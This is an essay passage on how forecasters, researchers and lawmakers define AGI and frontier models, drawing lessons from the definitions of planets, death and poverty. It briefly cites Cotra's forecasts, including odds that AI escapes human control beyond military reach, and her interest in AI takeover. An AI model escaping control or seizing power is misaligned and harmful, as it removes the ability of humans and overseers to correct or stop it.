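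In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected the weaker question to resolve in 2026. By that October they expected October 2027, although models had improved a great deal in between. Some slippage is normal, because each month that passes rules out the earliest dates. But people also seem to have been paying attention to the exact criteria. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which relied on the same criteria, one trader bet against it because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. At least for this trader, expecting a later date did not mean thinking that AI was slowing down.

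The estimate for the stronger question was April 2030 in early 2025, moved to 2033 that autumn, and is now April 2030 again. Although the date is the same, forecasters now expect the event in a little over three years, down from about five in early 2025.

The same problem can affect other forecasts that depend on the date of weak AGI. In October 2025, a question listed beside Anthony's asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and the median answer was 32.8. Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2030. If a model passes the Atari test in January 2027, the answer will be 36 months. If nobody tests that model until January 2029, the answer will be 12 months, and AI will appear to have advanced from weak AGI to superintelligence three times as fast.

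### Why did researchers answer both 2047 and 2116?

Forecasts can depend on wording even when the definition has no odd details. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, asking about the automation of all human work in two ways.

In one version, 1,714 people answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, 774 people answered questions about "full automation of labor", which would exist when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both versions included instructions to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

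Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do surgery too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected full automation of labor to take 122 years.

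Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. People may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and instead imagined how long employers would take to replace everyone.

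Another suggestion is that the word "occupation" made the researchers think of physical work. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last to be automated don't fit this very well. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science and then healthcare. But the researchers may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the rest received fixed years and supplied probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

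The dates are now mostly of historical interest. The same researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and it took about three. But the gap still shows that a careful definition printed above a question doesn't ensure that people answer the question as defined. They may have less reason to read it closely in a survey than on Metaculus, where a misreading loses them points.

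Keeping the flawed wording of the question about tasks did, however, let Grace and colleagues compare the answers over time. The 50% date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If they had rewritten the question in 2023 to close the gap, nobody could have told how much of the change came from the new wording.

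### Cotra's alternative to asking about AGI

In January 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, because the model still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. But she didn't find the dispute very interesting. She tries to avoid the term "AGI" and suggested that forecasters predict something more concrete.

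Cotra proposed the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings to house the chips. She thinks this may be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this view crazy, so her milestone exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" had hidden. Chalmers's method of banning the word works in much the same way.

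The milestone is more useful for argument than for scoring forecasts. Nobody will remove all the humans to test whether AI has reached it, and Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the work and it is unclear whether the few people still involved are replaceable. She has a good reason to accept this difficulty, because her professional interest is in whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would soon stop running.

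In the same month Cotra also gave separate odds on four extreme events by the end of 2026:

- 10% that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress
- 5% that an AI system could beat the world's best expert in any field at achieving ambitious long-term goals
- 2.5% that a self-sufficient AI population would exist
- 0.5% that AI systems would escape human control so thoroughly that even the US military couldn't stop them

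People use "AGI" to mean something close to the first two, and sometimes seem to worry about the last. If Cotra had given a single forecast for "AGI by the end of 2026", it could therefore have been anywhere from 10% to 0.5%, depending on which meaning she chose, even with her views unchanged.

Separate milestones can still turn out to be ambiguous. Cotra had also listed ten ordinary tasks, five she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five it probably wouldn't. When she scored them in August, one was clear, because several systems had got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. A less clear one was whether AI could write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal or conference would publish. AI had by then resolved more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs,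 but readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she judged the prediction "beaten in spirit".

She couldn't decide whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and she consulted two AI models. According to one, this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while according to the other, it probably hadn't happened.

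Cotra also noticed that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The same bias affects Todd's scoring. A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems, so researchers can also train models on similar problems and reward them automatically. This works much less well for planning a wedding, which Cotra considered far beyond AI in August. A record made up only of precisely specified questions will therefore probably make AI seem to be advancing faster overall than it is.

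A narrow milestone may also need a proxy. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. Its forecasters had been extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, but they were unsure what length would be enough, or whether any length would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the company's engineers.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

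Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a list of tasks and a panel of judges. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. Do the same for a new novel
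3. Write accurate short biographies and obituaries
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

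If AI can do eight of the tasks in their bet, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

The bet handles the word "AGI" sensibly. The two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so neither has to concede that a winning system is AGI. They left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Unlike Metaculus's Atari test, the bet also allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so AI can't fail a task just because no company has attempted it.

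The weakness is in tasks 7, 8 and 9. If AI does the other seven tasks but none of these, Brundage will lose, so the result may depend on whether the judges find a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. One reader objected that such achievements would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that the terms favoured Marcus. For the scientific task, the judges will have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery, because AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

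Marcus and Brundage gave the judges broad discretion to deal with such cases. That makes the bet fairer but less predictable, because anyone who wants to know who is winning has to guess how the judges will rule. Marcus and Brundage also clarified some tasks later. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, they limited it to papers that build on mathematics already in computer-checkable form, and required AI to translate all 20 papers.

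### Do forecasters argue about AI or about the criteria?

People commenting on AI forecasting questions often argue about the resolution criteria. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader put money in because the market didn't depend on a Turing test, and another called the Metaculus version useless. This looks like the second kind of stalling, in which people shift from arguing about the subject to arguing about the word.

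Comments are a skewed sample, though, because somebody who thinks AI is improving quickly can enter an earlier date without commenting, whereas somebody who finds a loophole has to write about it.

Some arguments about criteria also end quickly. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether a question about AI songs on the music charts would count a song that a person wrote and an AI sang, or one that a person assembled from AI-made loops. The reader's estimate ran from 80% to 5%, depending on the answer. Somebody replied with a link to the resolution criteria. Without the criteria, two people who agreed completely about AI and music could have given those two numbers and believed they disagreed.

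Vague criteria cause longer arguments. The "weak AGI" market on Manifold would resolve yes only if "industry experts" agreed, and one would-be trader refused to bet on the grounds that industry experts are biased. In another Manifold market, about the predictions in *AI 2027*, the creator had to decide what it meant for AI to do "everything taught by a CS degree", and chose to require an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different and probably harder test, because a student can pass every computer science exam and still be a poor engineer, and a consensus can take years to form after the ability exists.

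Questions about what people claim can be ambiguous too. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI. If the question had covered 2026, they would have had to argue whether Greg Brockman's personal opinion that AGI had arrived counted as a claim by OpenAI.

Fast progress can make such an argument irrelevant. Before the 2025 mathematical olympiad, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* discussed whether a new model could count if somebody tested it afterwards on the most recent competition's problems, and who had the authority to decide. Models achieved gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems, and a year later several got full marks. The dispute about *Montezuma's Revenge* could end just as easily if somebody tested a leading model on the game and published the result.

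## What happened when other fields fixed a disputed term?

California's definition of a frontier model is little more than a year old, so its effect on debate over several decades is still unknown. Some official definitions in other fields are much older. Astronomers have had one for "planet" since 2006, American states have shared a legal definition of death since the early 1980s, and the US government has had an official measure of poverty since 1969.

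### Eight planets, by vote

In 2005 the astronomer Mike Brown and his team discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that is about a quarter more massive than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves names for such objects, had a procedure for naming small bodies but thought it couldn't use that procedure if Eris was a planet. So it decided to define "planet" first. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) argues that the IAU should have changed the naming procedure instead. The paper isn't neutral, since one of its writers, Alan Stern, led NASA's mission to Pluto and is a prominent critic of the IAU's definition. But Ron Ekers, the IAU's president at the time, also described the naming problem as the reason the IAU hurried to define the term, and admitted that it "seems ridiculous".

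The IAU's rules required it to publish scientific proposals months before a vote, but its leaders kept the proposed definition of "planet" secret until their 2006 assembly in Prague had begun, because they feared pressure from the press. The proposal would have made roundness the main test. Astronomers who study orbits objected angrily, and within about four days they had written a replacement. The definition that passed requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU, 2006). Pluto fails the last condition because it travels among thousands of other icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt. A footnote lists the eight planets by name to prevent disagreement about which objects qualify.

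Only 424 IAU members, out of the assembly's 2,412 participants, were at the closing session to vote, according to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008). Nobody counted the votes on the definition. The IAU reported "a great majority", but Owen Gingerich remembered a margin of about six votes. Gingerich had chaired the committee behind the original proposal and watched online. He may have been thinking of another vote that day, on a name for objects like Pluto, which failed by 183 to 186. The often-cited count of 411 voters comes from a separate resolution making Pluto the model for a new class of objects.

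Within days, about 300 scientists had signed a petition saying they did not agree with the definition and would not use it, CBS News reported. The Space Review reported that nearly all of them worked in the United States, and that teachers adapted to eight planets surprisingly quickly.

Metzger and colleagues say that planetary scientists have ignored the vote. They found 149 examples of researchers calling large moons such as Titan and Europa "planets", which the IAU's definition doesn't allow. These examples show that some specialists use the word differently, but not how many, because Metzger's team didn't count the papers that follow the IAU. Many of the examples are older than the vote, so they aren't evidence that anyone ignored it.

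The definition did not stop research either. Its vagueness gave astronomers something to work on, since the IAU hadn't said how clear a neighbourhood has to be. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, replaced the phrase with a number that compares a body's mass with the mass it would need to clear its orbit in 10 billion years:

Π = 807 × m ÷ a^(9/8)

Here m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's. A body with a score above 1 can clear its orbit. Earth scores 807, Mars (the lowest-scoring planet) about 54, and Pluto about 0.03. No known body in the Solar System scores between Mars and the dwarf planets, so astronomers could put the threshold almost anywhere in that wide gap and still get eight planets.

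The formula also helps with Stern's best-known objection. He complains in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* (Pearson, 2026) that Earth would stop being a planet if somebody moved it to the outer Solar System, where orbits are longer and harder to clear. By Margot's formula, Earth would remain a planet at Pluto's distance, with a score of about 13. But Mercury would score about 0.7 there and lose its status, so Stern is right that two identical bodies can fall into different categories because of where they are. Whether that is a fault depends on what the category is for. Someone studying how planetary systems form has good reason to care about orbits, while a geologist studying volcanoes may not. Brusse (2016) argues in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage* that the word "planet" had covered at least two useful concepts without distinguishing them.

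The 2006 definition's worst fault is that it requires a planet to orbit the Sun, which excludes all of the roughly 6,000 worlds astronomers have found around other stars. An IAU commission wrote a separate working definition for those in 2018. In late 2023 Margot began submitting resolutions for a new definition that would cover planets around the Sun and other stars. The letters in UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution* show that the IAU's division for planetary science declined to put his proposal forward as submitted, and wanted discussion and a consensus before any vote. That requirement is sensible, but the IAU hadn't insisted on it in 2006, so the definition is now much harder to replace than it was to adopt.

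On 28 April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to "Make Pluto a Planet Again". *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish* (Wong 2026) reports that he also used the hearing to defend a White House plan to cut NASA's science budget by 46%. The budget matters to anyone who wants to know more about Pluto. In August, Brown replied to Pluto's supporters in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* (2026) that a definition based only on a body's own properties would make the Moon a planet too. Stern accepts that consequence, so the two men agree about what each definition implies but disagree about which to use.

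This is fairly good evidence for the second kind of stalling, in which people argue about the word instead of the thing. Astronomers had used "planet" loosely for decades without much trouble, and the vote forced them to take sides. *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (Metzger, Sykes and colleagues, 2018) reports that astronomers stopped calling asteroids planets in the 1950s, after new research showed that they differed physically from the large planets. Astronomers made that change without a vote, and nobody is campaigning to reverse it. But the public was probably less attached to the asteroids than to Pluto, so the lack of a vote may not be the only reason the change caused so little dispute.

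### When is a person dead?

Doctors used to declare people dead when their hearts stopped. Ventilators made this harder because they could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had stopped working. Hospitals needed to know when they could turn a ventilator off, and transplant surgeons needed to know when they could take organs.

In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act with the help of medical and legal bodies. A presidential commission recommended it in 1981, and most states adopted it or a close variant. Under the act, a person is dead if either heartbeat and breathing have stopped irreversibly or there is "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain". The act also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards when deciding.

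These two sentences conflict. To diagnose brain death, doctors check that the patient is in a coma, can't breathe without help and has lost the reflexes that the brain stem controls, but they don't check every function of the brain. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that about half of the patients who meet these criteria still have a working hypothalamus, a small region that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. Read literally, the act would require doctors to test for the loss of hormones from this region and the nearby pituitary gland, but no country does so, according to Scientific American. Many patients whom doctors declare dead by accepted standards are therefore not dead by the wording of the law.

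The original scientific argument has also failed. In 1980 many experts believed that the brain coordinated the body's functions, so the rest of the body would soon die without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary published by The Hastings Center, explains that a body can in fact survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections to brain death, and her heart kept beating there until June 2018.

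One of the reasons for the act therefore no longer holds, but the act remains in force, and hospitals and transplant surgeons still need a rule. One can also believe that a person has died when the brain can never again support consciousness or breathing, even if the kidneys still work. This may be a better reason for the rule than the one its drafters wrote into the law.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to revise the act, and more than 100 outside experts and representatives took part. One option in its 2023 draft would have aligned the law with medical practice by requiring permanent coma and permanent loss of unaided breathing and brain-stem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that this would replace the death of the whole brain with the death of part of it. NYU Langone Health (2023) describes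 a study of comments from 41 organisations, some of which opposed any use of brain function to declare death. The American College of Physicians wanted a clarification but otherwise preferred to keep the act (press release, *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death*, 2023).

Part of this argument was about the change from "irreversible" to "permanent". A function has stopped irreversibly only if nobody could restore it. It has stopped permanently if it won't return by itself and nobody is going to try to restore it. A patient whose heart stopped a few minutes ago, and whom doctors have agreed not to resuscitate, may therefore meet the "permanent" standard but not the "irreversible" one. If that patient is an organ donor, the choice of word determines whether surgeons may begin removing organs.

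The commission suspended the work in September 2023 because it feared that too few states would adopt a revision, so the 1980 wording remains. *By Statute or by Common Law?*, by the committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), calls the work "paused", while *The Enigma of Brain Death* treats it as abandoned.

A uniform law is valuable because it ensures that a person who is legally dead in one state is also legally dead in the next. If only half the states had accepted the new wording, the commission would have created the kind of difference the act was meant to prevent. Many other rules depend on the time of death, including those on inheritance, life insurance, murder charges and organ donation. A legislator who reopens the definition can affect all of these rules, and may end up with a worse law.

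The act's second sentence has made the bad wording less of a problem. It refers doctors to accepted medical standards, so medical societies can improve the tests without approval from 50 legislatures. It also lets hospitals carry on without a revised act, which may be why legislators have felt so little urgency. But families who challenge a diagnosis in court can still cite the words "all functions".

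### Three times the price of food

In 1963 and 1964, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, worked out how much income families of different sizes needed. She had no official standard for rent or clothing, but the Department of Agriculture had published food plans, and a 1955 survey showed that families spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. So she multiplied the cost of the department's cheapest plan by three. A family whose food would cost $1,000 a year under that plan counted as poor if its income was below $3,000.

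This was a clever use of the data she had, but Orshansky wasn't the first to draw a poverty line. Americans had been drawing unofficial ones since at least 1904, according to a historical summary published by HHS, the federal health department. The government began using Orshansky's in 1965, for President Johnson's War on Poverty, and made it official in 1969. It also began adjusting the thresholds for overall consumer prices instead of food prices. Apart from small technical changes, officials have used the same method since.

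Families now spend closer to an eighth of their budgets on food, so Orshansky's reason for multiplying by three no longer holds. Multiplying by eight would have made her line 2.7 times as high. This doesn't prove that the official line is 2.7 times too low, since families spend a smaller share on food partly because they are richer. But Fisher, who wrote the standard history of the thresholds, mentions a Gallup poll from around 1990 in which Americans on average set the poverty line higher than the government did.

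The official measure also counts only cash income before tax. It therefore leaves out food stamps, housing assistance and tax credits, which have become some of the main ways the government helps poor families. Tax credits could lift millions of families out of hardship while barely changing the official poverty rate. The measure is also not adjusted for rent, which is much higher in San Francisco than in rural Mississippi.

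Critics soon began making these points, and they still do. In 1995, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a completely new measure. Economists mostly argue about what families need and which resources to count, so there is little sign of the second kind of stalling. Part of that argument is about the definition, but choosing a definition here means choosing whom the government should help.

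The official poverty measure is hard to change partly because eligibility for benefits depends on it. Each year the Census Bureau updates the poverty thresholds, which it uses for statistics. The health department then derives a simpler set of figures from them, the poverty guidelines, which determine who qualifies for benefits, as the Oregon Center for Public Policy's *How we measure poverty* explains. In most states, for example, adults can get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, if they earn up to 138% of the guideline for their household. If statisticians raised the thresholds, the guidelines would rise too, more people would qualify for Medicaid, and the government would have to pay for them. If statisticians adjusted the thresholds for local rents, money would move from states with low rents to states with high rents. A technical correction would then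 become a budget fight, and every member of Congress from a state that lost money would have a reason to oppose it.

Congress could avoid some of this by changing 138% to another number, so the link makes revision difficult but not impossible. The link also doesn't fully explain the resistance to revision, since governments dislike reporting that a new calculation has raised poverty. In 1968, before most of today's programmes relied on the thresholds, the Social Security Administration tried to raise them slightly to reflect better living standards, and the Bureau of the Budget refused.

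Since 2011 the Census Bureau has published a supplemental poverty measure alongside the official one. It bases its thresholds on what families spend on necessities, adjusts them for local housing costs, counts benefits and tax credits as income, and subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working. The officials who designed it said from the start that it would not be used to decide who gets benefits, so they could improve it without causing anyone to lose them.

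Congress temporarily expanded a tax credit for parents in 2021, and the expansion had ended by 2022. Between those two years, child poverty rose from 5.2% to 12.4% by the supplemental measure but fell slightly, from 15.3% to 15.0%, by the official one. Journalists and politicians argued about the supplemental figures, so the old official definition didn't prevent people from seeing what had happened. But a family's eligibility for Medicaid still depends on guidelines derived from 1960s food prices.

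### Why the definitions lasted

Argument continued in all three cases, and critics kept publishing rival definitions for decades. The official wording proved difficult to change. People left it in place and added a separate definition for planets around other stars, a set of medical standards for death, and a second poverty measure. These additions allowed research and hospital work to continue, but they also removed some of the pressure to fix the original definitions.

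The wording of the definitions of death and poverty lasted partly because other rules depend on it. No comparable rules depend on the definition of a planet, which is hard to change because the IAU now wants a consensus and the two camps don't have one. But astronomers who dislike that definition can ignore it, whereas a hospital has to follow the law on death and a family can't choose a more generous poverty line.

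These histories probably make fixed definitions look more troublesome than they usually are. People remember Pluto's reclassification because they are still arguing about it. Most technical definitions cause no public argument, so people rarely write histories of them.

These cases may also be a poor guide to AI, because the things being defined changed slowly or not at all. Pluto is the same as it was in 2005, and people die much as they did in 1980. Mostly, knowledge or hospital equipment changed. The food share that Orshansky used took decades to become badly outdated. In AI, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100% in about eight months. The committee on the definition of death worked for two years before it stopped. If a committee spent that long defining "frontier model", hardly anyone would still be using the models it was writing about.

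AI also differs from Pluto because companies can respond to a definition. A company can train a model with slightly fewer operations to stay below a threshold, or distil a large model into a small one. Poverty is the closest comparison, because a parent may turn down extra hours at work to keep Medicaid. Unlike that parent, a company can also hire lobbyists to change the threshold.

AI definitions could be easier to change in one respect, because they may become outdated sooner. The poverty line's faults took so long to become serious that many programmes already depended on it by then. If a compute threshold stops making sense within two or three years, legislators may notice before many other rules refer to it. But they would have less time than this suggests, because New York and Illinois have already copied California's number. A federal licensing law that used the number would also give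 companies, investors and insurers reasons to plan around it from the day it passed.

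## When should an operational definition be revised, and who should revise it?

Scientists have replaced their standards for measuring temperature several times, usually by using the old standard to build a better one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, studied how they did it after noticing a problem with thermometers. As he explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, a mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. The obvious check, plotting the mercury's volume against its temperature, requires a thermometer one already trusts. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but testing the theory would also require a thermometer.

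People escaped this circle by starting with touch, a standard they knew was poor. They then made thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, and accepted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But touch and the thermoscope sometimes gave different results. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope gives one reading. Scientists decided to trust the thermoscope over touch, although they had first accepted it because it matched touch.

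Thermometers with numbers brought new disagreements. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. The nineteenth-century physicist Victor Regnault judged thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another, which the notes call comparability. If they didn't, that type was a poor standard.

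Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt a provisional standard, investigate with it, and use what they learn to refine or correct it. The idea comes from mathematics, where one can solve a problem by repeatedly improving a guess. For example, if the first guess for the square root of 2 is 1.5, averaging it with 2 ÷ 1.5 gives 1.4167, and repeating the step gives 1.4142. A mathematician uses the same formula at every step, but Chang admits that he has none for getting from a thermoscope to a thermometer.

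On this account, a fixed definition is a stage of inquiry. The standard has to stay the same for a while because people need comparable results to find out what is wrong with it, and they can't compare results if it changes every week.

An AI law could work in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave the public at risk. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But the act's definition limits that evidence, whereas Regnault could compare any thermometers he liked. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the act encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it. If smaller models began to cause serious harm, officials might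 be slow to hear about it.

Iteration can also fail. Chang gives the example of alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but was a dead end as a way of making gold. He claims only that successful iteration makes standards stable, and definitions of AGI may never become stable. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not the meaning of quality of life. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, some philosophers think poverty has too many aspects for a single scale, so people should measure it in several ways, depending on their goals and values. AGI is probably more like poverty than like temperature. If so, revision could leave us with several good definitions. Chang told psychiatrists worried about their constantly changing diagnoses that there may be many good ways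 to classify things, and that change is fine if each version builds on the last.

### Five signs that a definition needs revising

A good reason to revise a definition is that its proxy no longer tracks the risk; age alone is a poor reason. SB 53's count of training operations, for example, misses capable models that companies distil from larger ones. Officials could find out how often this happens by running the same tests of dangerous abilities on models above and below the threshold. If many models below it scored as high as those above it, the threshold would still measure the computation used in training, but it would be a poor guide to what a model can do.

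Another sign that a definition needs revision is that its verdict depends on an incidental detail of the test. Suppose a contract defined AGI as a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra would pass or fail depending on how much the software let it remember. The definition would fail Regnault's check, because two versions of the same instrument would give different results. The parties could fix the contract by specifying the software, though they might argue over whether memory is incidental to intelligence.

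A definition may also stop being useful because nearly everything qualifies, or nothing does. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. That is a lot for a category that the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. But a category is sometimes empty on purpose, as when President Biden's order set a threshold that no model had yet passed, because officials wanted to hear about the first ones that did.

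A definition may need revising because its purpose has changed, even if the models and the test are fine. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed with the group that AI policies differ enough to need different criteria for what they cover. This may soon matter in California, where SB 53 is mainly a transparency law but the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If officials used SB 53's definition to decide who must meet those standards, they would need to justify it again for that use.

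Finally, the test may no longer be possible to run. Metaculus's definition of weakly general AI, for example, limits how many SAT exams can be in a system's training data. Outsiders usually can't check this, so a leading model might fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Who can change a legal definition, and has anyone done so?

In Europe, Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives this power to the Commission, which "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 51*). A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under authority from a statute. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. This is much faster than passing a new law. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary,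 so it has little obligation to act, despite the word "shall".

The Commission hadn't used this power by October 2026, despite many requests. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

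California officials have less power. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. Scott Wiener's earlier proposals would have given officials more power. According to the California Legislature's summary, a version of his SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. SB 53 at first allowed the Attorney General to adjust which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power to address opposition to the bill, even though the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended thresholds that could be "readily updated to avoid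 ossification" by officials, in a passage quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to weigh factors including how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how easily it can tell, and whether anyone outside the company can verify the answer. The department must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the act. Counting operations does well on timing and simplicity but less well on verification, because outsiders usually have to estimate the total.

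These are good things to want from a legal definition, but none of them directly addresses whether the models it leaves out are dangerous. The department's task is to make the term apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the legislature warned in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risks. The department could therefore follow the review clause exactly and still recommend a definition that leaves those models out.

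The first review isn't finished. The department considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, three months before OpenAI released Astra. Its report is due by 1 January 2027, and the entry for it in California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing yet.

A sunset clause makes legislators choose whether to keep a law, because the law expires unless they renew it. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which created the defence committee on advanced AI, has one: "The requirements and authorities of this section shall terminate on December 31, 2027." Congress hasn't yet had to decide whether to renew the section. When a law with a sunset clause isn't renewed, its duties expire along with its definitions. The federal assault weapons ban lapsed entirely in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Legislators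 who just want to reconsider a number could have only that number expire and specify what replaces it if they don't act.

A definition can also change without anyone amending it. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in ..." general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation cites this approach with approval. But a company starting a long training run can't know what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes. In practice, the definition also depends on a fixed threshold, because the Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training exceeds a set number of operations.

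Part of the defence committee's job is to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems". Read literally, this description stops applying to a system once somebody builds it. That is fine for a committee that plans ahead, but nobody could base a company's duties on it.

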